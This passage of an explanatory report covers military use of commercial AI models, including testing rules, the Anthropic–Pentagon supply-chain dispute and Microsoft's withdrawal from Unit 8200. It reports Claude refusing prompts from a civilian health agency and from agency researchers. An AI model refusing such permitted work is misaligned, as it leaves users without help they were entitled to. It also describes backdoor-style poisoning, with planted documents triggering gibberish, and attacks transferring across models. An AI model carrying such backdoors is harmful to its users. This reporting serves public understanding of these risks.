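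Existing US rules are mostly less specific. As Pistillo and Stix summarise them, Pentagon principles require AI to be reliable and governable, meaning it does its job dependably and staff can switch it off if it misbehaves. The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 requires realistic testing and a senior review for autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human input. Software that ranks targets for a person to approve does not normally need that review, even if the person approves every target.

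The Pentagon has also put more weight on speed. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office that oversees operational testing to 46 people, about half its previous size. His January 2026 AI strategy called for the military to be able to deploy the latest models within 30 days of public release, and stated that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfect alignment. Staff could run a new model on a stored set of verified cases within days, but tests with reviewers and a determined mock enemy would be hard to finish in a month.

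### Should armies avoid commercial models?

Khlaaf and colleagues doubt that a commercial model can ever be secure enough for this work, however much an army tests it. They start from traceability, the requirement to document where every part of a military system came from. Developers train commercial models on vast amounts of web text and on ratings by workers whom the military customer can't trace. An enemy could plant harmful text on the web, or a rater could deliberately reward bad answers.

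Like Feldman and colleagues, they warn that an enemy can practise attacks on the original commercial model. Personal data in the model could also help a hostile state identify people to watch or attack. They conclude that military systems and personal data may need to be insulated from commercial models. They recommend that governments assess whether they can build military-only models without commercial sources, and whether such models would be more accurate.

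Experiments support the concern about planted text. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues estimated that someone could have tampered with 0.01% of some large image collections for $60. In 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that 250 planted documents could make models with up to 13 billion parameters write gibberish after a trigger phrase. Gibberish is easy to notice, however, and it would probably be harder to make a model overlook one kind of launcher without its users noticing.

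Many attacks that work on one model also work on others, but not reliably, so Khlaaf and colleagues overstate the risk when they write that attackers can always construct attacks that work on all existing models. Targeting is still unusually exposed to attack, because the enemy supplies much of the model's input. Even on a classified network, a model processes enemy messages and images of enemy vehicles.

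They also concede that a military-only model would still have the inaccuracy of neural networks, and that outsiders who could observe enough of its outputs could still extract training data.

The best argument against training a separate military model is that it may be worse than a commercial one and arrive later. In 2023 Bloomberg, the financial data company, trained a large language model partly on its own archive, but researchers soon found that GPT-4, a general-purpose model, did better on several financial tasks. Cost is another obstacle. Ben Cottier and colleagues estimated in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (2024) that the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. By comparison, the Pentagon's July 2025 contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI were worth up to $200 million each, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

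While an army waits for its own model, it keeps using its existing methods, which are prone to false tips from informants and mistakes by tired analysts. If a commercial model would prevent some of those errors, waiting also leads to deaths.

This reply is convincing for translating, searching and summarising, where broad knowledge of language matters most. It is weaker for detecting vehicles, because a much smaller model can do that job and the US military already has millions of labelled images. It also relies on the assumption that a model that does better on general tests makes fewer targeting errors than the people and software it replaces. No known published comparison shows this.

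### Contract limits and limits in the model

Testing can show what a model does, but someone must also decide what an army may use it for. Governments set limits through law and policy, and companies can add their own.

| Limit | Who can change it | What happens if a user ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Contract or usage policy | The company and the customer | Nothing at first; the company can object or end the contract if it finds out |
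| Trained refusal | Anyone able to retrain or edit the model | The model declines, though not reliably |
| Filter outside the model | Whoever runs the surrounding software | The software blocks the request |
| Access to a cloud service | The company that runs the servers | The company can switch the service off |

A company that publishes a model's weights has little control over its use beyond the usage policy. Meta's policy for Llama prohibited military use until November 2024, when the company made an exception for US national security agencies and their contractors. Reuters reported that month that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built a military chat model on Llama. Meta called this unauthorised, but it could not withdraw a model that the researchers had already downloaded.

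Anthropic also depended largely on its contract to enforce its military usage policy. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the company had no technical means of enforcing the policy and could not see directly how the Pentagon used Claude. Claude Gov, the version for national security users, had a monitor that scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic could not read the scores and the monitor could not block anything.

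The same order also describes a limit that came from the model's behaviour rather than from the terms of use. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency and its suppliers to fix this, and nobody had to renegotiate what the agency was allowed to do.

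### Anthropic and "any lawful use"

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon was over contract terms. In autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare.

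Most reporting on the war describes AI ranking targets for a person to approve. Neither exception would have stopped Claude from doing this in Iran, so the dispute was not about that use.

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He threatened either to declare the company a supply-chain risk or to use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, the day before the bombing of Iran began, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's products. The Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two separate laws in early March, and Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts.

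On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She noted that officials had dropped their claim that the company had backdoor access to Claude once it was installed, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the majority found it sufficient that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes two incidents that the majority also relied on: Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible military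 operation would violate its terms. The dissenting judge thought that the law required hostile intent, but the majority disagreed.

Those two incidents show why it matters to distinguish a model's behaviour from its contract terms. A model's refusal can interrupt an officer in the middle of a task, while a dispute over terms does so only if the company can cut off access or persuade the customer to stop. The majority's point about training and updates applies to every company that trains a model for the Pentagon, including Anthropic.

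Supporters of the government reply that a commander cannot plan around a supplier's objections. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argues that a company which keeps control over lawful military uses creates operational uncertainty. That is a good reason for the Pentagon to choose another supplier, which Lin agreed it was free to do, but a weaker one for stopping contractors from using Claude in unrelated work. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports the opposite concern: 17 former officials told the appeals court that the ruling would discourage companies from setting any safeguards.

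The case was still open in late November. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

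On 20 November Emil Michael told CNBC that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He also said that Anthropic's terms prohibited battlefield management and weapons development. Those prohibitions are much broader than the two exceptions in the court record, though he may have meant the company's standard terms.

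### What the other suppliers accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement within a day or so of Trump's order. The extract it published lets the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes, but the models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. This restriction adds little to rules the Pentagon already has to follow, though OpenAI said it had tied the agreement to those rules as they stood at the time, so that later changes would not loosen it. After criticism, OpenAI added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. It also said it would run the models only in the cloud, keep its own safety filters and involve security-cleared staff, which gives it some control beyond the contract.

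Axios reported in February 2026 that xAI had accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified systems. *US Federal Government And Anthropic* (Harris and Cho) reports that by 1 May the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other companies on those systems. The Information, citing an unnamed source, reported that Google's agreement allowed any lawful government purpose. The agreement reportedly describes domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight as unintended uses, but gives Google no veto over lawful operations. Google also reportedly agreed to adjust its safety filters at the government's request, which would let the Pentagon influence the model's behaviour as well as the terms of its use.

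The full contracts are not public. The known terms allow a model to rank targets as long as a person approves, but they don't specify how often the model may be wrong or how long the person must spend on the review.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft had more leverage because Unit 8200 was using its servers. In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported that the unit was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls in Microsoft's Azure cloud. Intelligence sources said staff had used the recordings to research bombing targets in Gaza. Microsoft had said in May that it had found no evidence that its technology had been used to harm people there, but it opened a second review after the report.

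On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. He said Microsoft's terms did not allow mass surveillance of civilians. The company had checked its own business records, such as records of the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands, without reading the ministry's files. It could therefore confirm parts of the reporting but not see what the recordings contained or which strikes they had informed.

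The withdrawal covered only certain services, and Microsoft continued its cybersecurity work for Israel. The withdrawal also came too late to keep the recordings from Unit 8200. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved them out of Microsoft's cloud within days of the first article, and sources said it planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud.
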